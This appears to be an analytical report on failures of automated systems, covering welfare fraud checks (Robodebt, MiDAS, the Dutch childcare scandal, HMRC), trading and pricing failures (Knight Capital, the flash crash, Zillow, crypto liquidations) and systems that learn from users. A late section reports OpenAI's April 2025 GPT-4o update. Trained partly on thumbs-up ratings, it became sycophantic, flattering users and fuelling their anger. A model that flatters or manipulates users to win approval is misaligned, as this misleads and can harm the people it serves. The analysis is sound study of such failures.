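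The share of cases MiDAS decided alone depends on what counts as "alone". The agency's 2017 figures imply 64%, but the federal court cites an agency estimate of about 14.8%. In some cases, most of the steps had a person's name beside them and the others had the word "batch", which meant the software. Staff who decided cases themselves were supposed to follow the same if-then rules as the software.

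The agency refunded $20.8 million after the review. In January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic decisions stopped, a court approved a $20 million settlement in a separate class action. About 3,000 people share that money (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The group is so small partly because the state's Supreme Court, applying a filing deadline, limited the case to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022). MiDAS had been making fraud findings for 17 months by then.

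### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of registered childcare. It used to pay most allowances in advance and check them later. In 2013, after news that Bulgarian gangs had collected Dutch allowances, politicians demanded a tougher approach. That year the authority began using a risk classification model to choose which applications officials should examine.

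The model gave each application a risk score based on many indicators learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that using it was discriminatory. Amnesty International called the model a self-learning algorithm in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation for the scores.

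Training a model on past findings can make one group look riskier than another when it isn't. Suppose a fifth of all applications contain a mistake, whatever the applicant's nationality, and officials check 10% of applications from Dutch citizens and 30% of those from foreigners. They will find mistakes in 2% of all the Dutch citizens' applications and 6% of the foreigners'. A model that counts unchecked applications as correct will rate foreigners as three times as risky and select more of their applications for checks. The model of police patrols has the same mechanism, but nobody seems to have measured how strong it was in the Dutch system.

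A high score led to an investigation, and officials then decided whether to stop the allowance, demand back years of past payments, or refuse a payment plan to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence. Many families came under suspicion without the model being involved. Special teams investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to their clients as a group.

The authority's reading of the law determined the size of the debts. A parent who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the entire allowance. Someone who had paid €1,900 of a €2,000 contribution could have to repay an €8,000 allowance. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

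The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee said that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. It promised each victim at least €30,000. Estimates at the time put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000, and many were still waiting for full compensation.

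### Travel records and the UK's child benefit checks

The UK pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who usually have to live in the country to receive it. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, often doesn't hear from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can keep paying for years after the family emigrates. In 2024 it began comparing its records with travel data from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what followed.

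The rule selected anyone whose travel records suggested they had been out of the UK for at least 12 weeks. Airlines supply these records before departure, so someone who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. The comparison used only flights, so someone who flew out and returned by ferry or train could appear to still be abroad. A family in Northern Ireland could fly out from Belfast, fly home to Dublin and drive across the border without creating a record of their return.

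HMRC knew that the Home Office's travel data couldn't prove where anyone lived. In the pilot, the Home Office compared a random sample of 200,000 claimants with this data and returned 4,262 matches. Experienced staff then checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, for signs that these claimants still worked in the UK. HMRC removed 527 matches because of the payroll check and 79 for other reasons, such as the claimant having died. It suspended payments to the other 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit investigations.

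Three things changed before the wider launch in August 2025. HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process because the experienced staff weren't available in time and it thought the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. It also sent anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area a form with 73 questions, up from 14. The third change was that the travel data covered five years instead of one. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC didn't notice at first because the share of claimants with a match was about the same as before. A workshop of operational and policy staff had agreed the first two changes, and no senior official was responsible for approving them.

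HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants by the end of October. It opened 268 cases in one week in early September and 5,240 in one week in late October. Around mid-October, it realised that many of the people calling to complain were eligible. It stopped opening cases at the end of the month and trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check. By mid-November, it had restored 5,327 payments based on that check alone.

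By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, and about 100 cases were still open, according to the latest figures, which its chief executive gave in a letter to Parliament (Marks, 2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants (90%) were eligible. Some published totals are smaller. The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a figure of over 8,000 eligible claimants, which seems to leave out the 5,327 whose payments HMRC restored after the payroll check.

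HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but it couldn't tell the auditors how long people had waited on average. By April 2026 it had also paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, an average of about £63 each. It estimated the savings from the exercise at £60 million.

HMRC told the auditors that it had used no automated decision-making and that staff had suspended each payment by hand, following guidance, although press coverage made it look as if software had cut off families by itself. By HMRC's account, a human was in the loop for every decision. But without the payroll check, those staff had little to go on except the travel match and a few basic exclusions, so they could hardly have told a family in Belfast from one that had moved to Spain.

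The missing check explains only part of the harm. If HMRC had done it before suspending payments, about 5,300 eligible families would have kept their payments, but around 9,000 others would still have lost theirs for a time. HMRC did the check in the pilot and still suspended payments to 1,411 eligible claimants out of 3,656. It took the pilot's results as support for suspending payments before hearing from the claimant.

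That policy saved little money in each case. At 2026–27 rates, a family with one child receives £27.05 a week. At the pilot's success rate, suspending payments to 100 such families for four weeks would withhold about £6,600 from ineligible families and £4,200 from eligible ones. When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it gave people a month to reply before suspending payments. It restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail data, and began with 50 cases a week.

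### What a reviewer could have caught

None of the four cases meets all three conditions for a fully automated learning system.

| Case | Was the decision automated? | Was the feedback automated? | Was the model retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Mostly, with more staff in later versions | No | No, it used a fixed formula |
| MiDAS | Entirely in some cases, partly in others | No | No, it used fixed rules |
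| Dutch childcare benefits | No, the model chose whom to check and officials decided | No, officials' findings supplied the labels | Yes, according to Amnesty International |
| HMRC | No, according to HMRC | No | No, it used a fixed matching rule |

Robodebt is probably the best-known example of an algorithm harming the public. Its central calculation was a division simple enough to do by hand. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes that Robodebt wasn't technically an AI system, but he summarises the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop".

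Whether a human would have helped depends on what that person could find out. Under the old Australian procedure, an officer who called the employer in the A$26,000 example would have learned that the job lasted six months, and the debt would have disappeared. HMRC's payroll check likewise worked because it added evidence that the travel data lacked. But Michigan's investigators often relied on the same averaged wages as the computer and reached the same wrong answer. Australia's 2015 trials also included a manual version in which staff based debts on the tax office's figures when people didn't reply, and its errors would have been much the same as the software's.

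This fits the experimental finding that reviewers add most when they have information the model lacks. It also means that review takes a lot of staff time. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, Australian officers would have needed 43 years to examine the 866,857 mismatches. The department could have investigated properly only if it had investigated far fewer people. That might not have lost it much money, because the Royal Commission thought that the files that officers had already reviewed in those years had probably yielded most of the money.

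A reviewer of single cases would also have struggled to notice some of the faults. The accidental switch from one year of travel data to five did not show in any single file. Finding it required comparing the new batch with the pilot, and the one figure that HMRC compared, the share of claimants with a match, happened to look normal. Reading a random sample of 100 matches before suspending anyone would have been a better check. If 59% of those people were eligible, as in the first rollout, even a rushed reviewer would have noticed.

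### Complaints that didn't reach the rule

All four agencies received evidence that something was wrong, but often used it to correct individual cases without changing the rule. In Australia, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set aside debts because an average couldn't prove what someone had earned. The department followed their orders in those cases and kept averaging for everyone else. The first-level decisions weren't public, so other people couldn't easily cite them. When a woman took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method.

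Michigan had similar warnings. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that auditors found judges upheld the finding of fraud in only 8% of appeals. People who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, so the figure is weak evidence about the other decisions, but it was low enough to justify checking a sample of them. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the agency also had a backlog of more than 26,000 appeals by April 2015. The post office kept returning letters as undeliverable, but MiDAS kept sending new ones to the same addresses and treating the lack of a reply as fraud.

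HMRC reacted much faster, within two to four weeks of the problem becoming visible. It might have reacted even sooner if it had watched different figures. Total complaints about child benefit checks didn't rise, but calls from people under investigation rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 1,131 two weeks later, and from 4% to 13% of open cases. HMRC had targets for ineligible claims and money saved, but none for how eligible people were faring. The Detail and the Guardian also helped by exposing the faulty travel data, as The Detail describes in *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

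Any system that learned from the outcomes of these cases would have had a problem, because some outcomes arrived sooner than others. By the end of November 2025, HMRC had closed about 11,800 cases and found only 8% of the claimants ineligible. By the end of February 2026, the figure was 41%. Eligible people had a strong reason to reply quickly, and those who didn't reply had their cases closed later. A model retrained in November would have learned that about 8% of travel matches correctly identified an ineligible claimant, compared with 41% if it had been retrained in February.

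Even the later figure isn't fully reliable as a label. HMRC stopped payments to people who never replied, so its count of ineligible claimants probably includes some who had moved house or couldn't cope with the form. Some people came forward afterwards, and the count fell from 9,600 to 9,300 between March and July 2026. Robodebt and MiDAS also treated failure to reply as an admission. If an agency retrained a model on such outcomes, the model would learn to flag people who don't answer letters, and each new unanswered letter would seem to confirm its predictions.

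### Harm from policy and law

Some of the worst effects would have occurred without software. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule turned a missing €100 into a debt of thousands, regardless of how the family had been chosen for investigation. Michigan's fourfold penalty was set by statute. HMRC had already been suspending payments at the start of similar, smaller investigations. In Australia, government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal sent to the Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed.

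Automation let agencies apply these policies to many more people, much faster. Without it, the Australian department couldn't have sent as many notices in a week as it used to conduct reviews in a year. Automation also removed people who might have refused to go along. Michigan's staff had avoided labelling claimants as fraudsters because they thought the penalty was too harsh, so the policy was milder in practice than on paper. The software applied the written policy to everyone, and went further by treating a failure to respond as intent to defraud.

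Courts haven't always given people a remedy for faulty automated decisions. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a case about MiDAS, the judge saw strong evidence that the system's procedures failed basic requirements of due process. But he refused to let the claimants sue as a group, because some had received confusing notices, some had received none, and the amount of human involvement varied from case to case. A system that fails people in different ways can therefore be harder to challenge in court. In 2023, the Sixth Circuit ruled for two agency supervisors against the four remaining plaintiffs, because the procedures in their cases hadn't violated any clearly established law.

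The Australian inquiry recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a clear way for people to have them reviewed. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that such reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes. That seems right for Robodebt, where people could already seek review and won, but the department ignored the implications. Publishing the tribunal's decisions, or requiring the department to appeal any ruling it didn't intend to follow, might have ended the scheme sooner than another right of appeal would have.

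### What inquiries can't measure

Governments set up inquiries after scandals, so these four cases can't show how often automated benefit checks fail. Nobody has counted how many such programmes agencies have run, and those that wrongly cut off a few hundred people, or people who didn't complain, may never have led to an inquiry.

The error rate in the travel checks wasn't unusual for HMRC. In its other child benefit investigations, half of the people it contacts turn out to be eligible. In its old tax credit investigations, the figure was about 60%, almost the same as in the 2025 travel checks. The travel checks combined that error rate with immediate suspension, a very long form and a rapid increase in cases.

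The numbers also come largely from the agencies under investigation. The National Audit Office hadn't audited HMRC's figures, and Michigan reviewed its own decisions. HMRC couldn't say how many claimants had received the long form, though it believed most had. Early counts were especially unreliable. Michigan's 93%, for example, covered only the first batch of computer decisions.

Inquiries are much better at establishing who knew what, and when. No experiment would have uncovered the advice that Australian officials ignored or the staff shortage behind HMRC's decision to move the payroll check. But an inquiry can't rerun the programme with a reviewer in place, so its claim that better oversight would have prevented the harm is a judgement. HMRC's restart comes closest to a test. By late July 2026, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new cases under the revised rules and closed about 650. Almost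 half of the claimants in the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. Most of the cases were still open, though, and the first rollout's figures had changed a lot between the early and late closures.

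## Investigations of failures in automated trading and pricing

HMRC took two to four weeks to react after its travel checks had visibly gone wrong. Trading software can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before its owners identify the faulty program. Investigators can reconstruct such failures almost to the second because exchanges record the time of every order and listed companies have to disclose large losses.

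### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, one of its programs bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back to 2003.

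The program was a router called SMARS. It took a customer's order, known as the parent order, and sent one or more smaller child orders to the exchanges to fill it. An old function of the router, Power Peg, used to count the shares it had traded and stop sending child orders when the parent order was complete. The failure developed in five steps:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
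2. In 2005, Knight moved the count to a different part of the router's code. Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.
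4. From 27 July, Knight copied the new code to the router's servers in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.
5. On 1 August, the programme opened and orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares it had already traded.

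The router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 small orders. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own in 74 others. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

Releasing the code in stages didn't reveal the problem, probably because no order used the flag until the programme opened. From 8:01 on the morning it opened, an hour and a half before the market did, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

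Senior staff were monitoring the system when trading began and saw large positions building up, but their screen didn't show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, and nobody had connected that limit to the router. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in under a second. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups already had one for some strategies.

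The technicians then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. As a result, orders with the flag started Power Peg on those servers too. Rollback failed because the old version contained the fault and the orders that triggered it were still arriving. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

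The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the new code's installation could have prevented the episode. It also criticised Knight for learning too little from an accident in October 2011, when a trading desk quoted prices based on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight had fixed that one system without checking whether other systems could send faulty orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

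### A sell order that followed the volume

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 erased about $1 trillion from the value of US shares within minutes, though they soon recovered most of the loss. No single program seems to have malfunctioned as Knight's did. Staff from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their main findings to 30 September 2010.

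According to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, investors were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. An institutional investor then used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, which follow the S&P 500 share index and were worth over $4 billion. The two staffs found that the program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however quickly. It finished in about 20 minutes. The same investor had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mixture of manual trading and several programs.

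Much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold a position for seconds or minutes. They bought contracts from the large seller and quickly sold them on, often to each other, so high volume did not mean that there were plenty of buyers, as it usually does. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

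Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and high-frequency traders resell each contract from the large seller h more times. The volume in the next minute is then

10,000 + 0.09 × (1 + h) × (volume in the last minute).

With no reselling, the volume settles at about 11,000 contracts a minute, of which the program sells 990. If each contract is resold four times, the volume settles at about 18,200 and the program sells 1,640, even though no new investor has arrived to buy them. With more than about ten resales per contract, both grow without limit. Resales have the same effect as prominence in Hardt's video example.

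Not everyone accepts that the sell order caused the crash. CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, replied that the order was legitimate, made up little more than 1% of the day's volume, and mostly went through while prices were rising again. Economists who studied the trading records concluded that high-frequency traders made the fall worse by competing with other traders to sell. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) describes analyses in which most of the largest traders had both bought and sold, so there was no obvious one-sided pressure on prices. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with using software on the day of the crash to place large sell orders he meant to cancel.

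Chilton thought there was "no one culprit", which is hard to disprove because nobody can observe what would have happened that afternoon without the sell order. The slower sale of the same size suggests that the pacing rule mattered, although the market may also have been calmer during that sale.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading, or blocks trades outside a set range, when prices move too far too quickly. It works without anyone having to notice the problem. CME's version, called stop logic, deals with stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. When a chain of these sales would move the price too far, the exchange pauses trading so buyers have time to return.

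Stop logic paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds at 2:45 that afternoon, and the price then began to recover. In its response, quoted on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME recommended brief pauses like this one and uniform price limits across related markets. The timing suggests that the pause may have helped, but this is one event, and the price might have recovered anyway.

Individual shares had no coordinated pause, and many kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Many firms' trading programs shut off automatically because prices were moving so strangely. This protected each firm but removed so many buyers at once that some shares briefly traded for a cent.

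A long pause can also encourage the selling it is supposed to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a move of 5% and closed the market for the day after a move of 7%. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended it. Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors hurry to sell before a halt prevents them from doing so. Falling prices elsewhere also contributed, so this evidence isn't conclusive either. A five-second pause gives investors much less reason to hurry.

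Cutting off one firm that is sending faulty orders is easier to justify than pausing a whole market. If Knight had connected its $2 million limit to the router, the limit would have interrupted trading for Knight's customers, but other investors could have continued.

### Zillow's offers

Zillow, a US property website, ran a service called Zillow Offers that bought homes directly from owners, then renovated and resold them. To make an offer, it had to predict what a home would sell for several months later. In November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

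Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter because it had paid more than it now expected to get back. That is an average of about $31,000 for each of the roughly 9,800 homes it held, according to RISMedia (2021). Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it hadn't yet bought. It had already agreed to buy about 8,200 homes, so switching off the pricing software couldn't stop those losses.

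Owners could decline offers that were too low, so overestimates cost the company more than underestimates saved it. Suppose 1,000 homes are each worth $400,000, and the model values half of them $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low. Its average error is zero. If owners accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, the company buys 300 homes for too much and 100 for too little. It overpays by $4 million in total, an average of $10,000 per home bought.

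A test of the model on all 1,000 homes would miss this loss, because the owners' choices create it. The owners' approval also doesn't protect the company as a reviewer's might, since they gain from its mistakes. Labels are less of a problem than in the bank example, because homes that Zillow failed to buy often sold to someone else, and most US states make the sale price public. The company could therefore check many of the estimates that owners had rejected.

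There is little evidence about which decisions Zillow Offers automated. Software estimated home values, and in early 2021 Zillow began using its automatic estimate as the initial cash offer for some homes. Zillow's published results don't show how often employees changed an offer before a purchase. Homeowners had to agree to every sale, so no purchase happened without a human involved.

Besides its forecasting problems, Zillow couldn't renovate and resell homes as fast as it had planned, which pushed some sales into the next quarter and exposed it to price changes for longer. The company also wrote in its shareholder letter, quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, that the service would be consistently profitable only at a scale that needed too much capital. A lender or a shop with less money tied up in each decision can more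 easily survive a similar percentage error.

### Forced sales of cryptocurrency

On 10 October 2025, a US threat of 100% tariffs on Chinese goods sent cryptocurrency prices down sharply. Exchanges automatically closed a record $19 billion of positions that day, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). Galaxy, a crypto finance company, gives a lower total of over $17 billion.

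Most of these positions were perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who deposits $1,000 and bets on $10,000 worth of a coin. A 10% fall would use up the whole deposit, so the exchange's software liquidates, or closes, the position when the price has fallen by 9%. If the price drops by 12% before the software can sell, the position has lost $1,200, and someone else has to cover the $200 beyond the deposit.

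A forced sale pushes the price down, which can bring other traders to their own limits and trigger more forced sales. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, measured this effect on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every trade. The strength of the chain is

λ = k × ρ,

where k is how far the price falls for each dollar of forced sales, as a fraction, and ρ is how many dollars of further sales the exchange forces per unit of that fall. In the first half hour of the crash, $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.33%, and a fall of that size forced about $19.5 million of further sales, so λ was about 0.195. An initial shock of V dollars eventually produces V/(1 − λ) dollars of sales. At 0.195, the chain adds about 24% to the original shock, while at 1 or more it wouldn't stop by itself.

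This is surprisingly weak for the largest liquidation event on record. A second estimate compares $644 million of forced sales in the first half hour with $733 million over the following 16 hours or so, and gives a λ of 0.12. It probably understates the effect, because it treats every sale in the first half hour as part of the original shock, including those that earlier sales had triggered. But the first estimate doesn't have this problem and is also far below 1.

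Hyperliquid's backstop fund limited the chain of liquidations by absorbing 63% of the positions the exchange was closing, so they never reached the open market. In the worst minute, the fund absorbed $576 million of the $641 million in forced sales. Garcia Seuma predicts that chains will be stronger on exchanges without such a fund, but hasn't yet tested this. The measurement also covers only one exchange. Traders compare prices across exchanges, so forced sales on one can trigger liquidations on another, and nobody has measured that larger feedback loop.

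When liquidation and reserve funds can't cover the losses, exchanges turn to auto-deleveraging, which closes profitable traders' positions and uses their profits to fill the gap. Most exchanges choose which positions to close by a fixed formula, profit multiplied by leverage. Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took $45 million to $52 million more from these traders than it needed to cover the losses.

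Auto-deleveraging can also set off further sales. Suppose a trader has bet $1 million on one coin rising and $1 million on a similar coin falling, so that a general fall costs them little. If the exchange closes the winning bet, another 10% fall costs them $100,000. The law firm Seward & Kissel warns that the exchange may then liquidate the rest of the portfolio. Jaupi's *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash* reports that BitMEX, an exchange that introduced the standard formula in 2016, blamed this feedback loop for heavy losses among professional traders.

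Faulty systems also contributed. Binance, the largest exchange, acknowledged "technical issues" and paid about $283 million in initial compensation, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025). Its reference prices for three coins were also wrong for 39 minutes. According to CoinDesk (2026), Binance later argued that about 75% of the day's liquidations came before those price errors. Binance has an interest in this conclusion, and the remaining 25% would still be billions of dollars.

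FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* notes that crypto markets lack the automatic trading halts common in other markets. A halt on one exchange might not have helped much, because the price could have kept falling on the others and the paused exchange would have reopened with more accounts in deficit.

### Which of these failures retraining could have prevented

The four cases have different causes, and none is a clear example of a model that failed because it learned from its own decisions.

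| Case | Was the decision automated? | Was the feedback automated? | Was a model retrained? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Yes, while staff watched | No | No, the code was fixed | Faulty software |
| Flash crash | Yes, by many firms' programs | The sell program read the volume every minute but collected no labels | Not the sell program, which followed a fixed rule | Interaction between systems |
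| Zillow Offers | Partly | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Wrong predictions in a changing market |
| October 2025 | Yes | Prices triggered the rules, but there were no labels | No, the rules were fixed | Interaction between systems, with some technical faults |

Retraining couldn't have helped Knight, because its router had no model to retrain. Even a perfect forecast of share prices wouldn't have prevented the failure, since one server hadn't received the new code and the function that counted filled shares had been moved. Continuous training would add to this kind of risk, because each new model is another release that a person or program has to install correctly.

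Retraining would probably have done little about the interactions. On ordinary days, a large order is easy to sell when volume is high, so retraining on the previous month's trades would have reinforced the rule that failed on 6 May. Crashes are also rare and unlike each other. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) found that early-warning signals differed across seven crypto crashes. Garcia Seuma tested several measures of the market's condition before a crash, including the amount of borrowing, and none predicted how severe the crash would be. A model trained on the six earlier crashes would have learned little from them.

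Updating during a crash is more promising when the same decision recurs. Hyperliquid used auto-deleveraging more than 40 times in about ten minutes, and *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) treats this as a task for an algorithm that adjusts after each round. Such an algorithm might distribute the losses better, but it would start only once the exchange was already short of money.

Zillow's forecasts are the best candidate for continuous training, since new sales data can correct a model after the market drifts. The delay before that data arrives limits the benefit. Suppose prices have been rising by 2% a month and homes take four months to resell. A model that expects the trend to continue values a $400,000 home at about $433,000. If prices stop rising, that valuation is $33,000 too high. The company won't see the error in its own resales for four months, though it would see it sooner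 in other people's sales. A company buying 1,000 homes a month at the model's valuation would overpay by $33 million for each month of delay.

Updating a model faster can also introduce errors. At the start of the pandemic, Zillow forecast that home prices would fall, but they rose to a record, according to Fortune (2021). Retraining on that rise would have corrected the low forecasts, but it could also have led the model to predict that the boom would continue. Capping the number of homes Zillow bought each month would have limited its losses even when the forecast was wrong.

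## Company records of systems that learned from their users

The trading failures mostly involved fixed rules, but social networks and chatbots often learn from their users' reactions, as advertising platforms learn from clicks. When such a system fails, outsiders depend on what the company publishes and what its employees leak. Three well-known cases differ in how much of the process was automatic.

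| System | Were its choices automated? | Was the feedback automated? | Was the model retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's GPT-4o update, 2025 | Yes, nobody approved each answer | Yes, users' thumbs up and down | Yes, but staff approved the release |
| Facebook's News Feed | Yes, software ordered the posts | Yes, likes, comments and shares | It used machine learning, but most of the dispute concerns weights that staff set by hand |
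| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Yes | Apparently | Microsoft hasn't said |

### Training on approval

Suppose people ask a chatbot to assess business plans that have a serious flaw. An accurate answer points out the flaw, and 60% of users give it a thumbs up. A flattering answer praises the plan, and 70% approve. If the chatbot flatters a share q of its users, its average approval is

0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.7 × q = 0.6 + 0.1q.

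This rises with q, so training on approval moves the chatbot towards flattering everyone, even though most users also approved of the accurate answer.

A simple training rule multiplies each answer's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%. If the chatbot starts by giving each answer half the time, it flatters 54% of users after one round, 82% after ten and 96% after twenty. An A/B test of the final version against the first would show approval rising from 65% to nearly 70%. The test can't reveal the problem because it measures approval, which is also what the training rewards.

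Approval is a proxy label, since users judge the advice before they find out whether the plan works. Companies therefore combine it with other signals, but these may not distinguish the two answers well. Suppose an automatic accuracy check gives the accurate answer 0.55 and the flattering one 0.50, while approval gives them 0.60 and 0.70. If the check counts for 70% of the total score and approval for 30%, the accurate answer wins by 0.565 to 0.560. If the check counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.58 to 0.57, and the chatbot learns to prefer it. If a perfect check scored the answers 1 and 0, the accurate one would win at any weight above about 9%.

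### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, particularly for users' mental health.

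To make such updates, OpenAI first trains the model on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

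OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles the example in which the weight of the accuracy check falls from 70% to 60%, but OpenAI didn't publish its weights or measure the effect of the thumbs ratings separately. It wrote only that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

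The offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. The A/B test looked good because the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. It measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the chatbot. The training had just rewarded the model for at least the first of these.

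OpenAI also had experts talk to the model before release. Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to its favourable metrics than to these impressions and released the update. Staff approved the release, so only the feedback in the updating process was automated. This failure differs from those in which a reviewer defers to the software, because the testers did notice something.

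OpenAI's experience justifies investigating testers' doubts about an update before release. Someone could have written a few dozen questions for which a wrong answer would flatter the user, and compared the two versions on them. This doesn't mean companies should always act on such doubts, because testers may also doubt many updates that turn out well, and OpenAI hasn't published how often testers are right.

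The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked because the earlier version didn't have the fault, unlike the one Knight Capital restored.

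OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to experts' conversations with a model, and planned an optional trial stage for users who want to give direct feedback. In a shorter first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help more when users later discover that the advice was bad than when they enjoy months of flattery and never find out.

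### How Facebook turned reactions into points

Chatbot users mostly affect their own conversations and, through their feedback, the chatbot's next version. Social network users also write the posts that others read, so a ranking system can change what people post.

Facebook's News Feed orders posts by a score that depends on how likely the user is to react to each one. In January 2018 the company changed the scoring to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), an article based on internal documents, lists the points Facebook assigned: 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a share without text, and 30 for a significant comment or share. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

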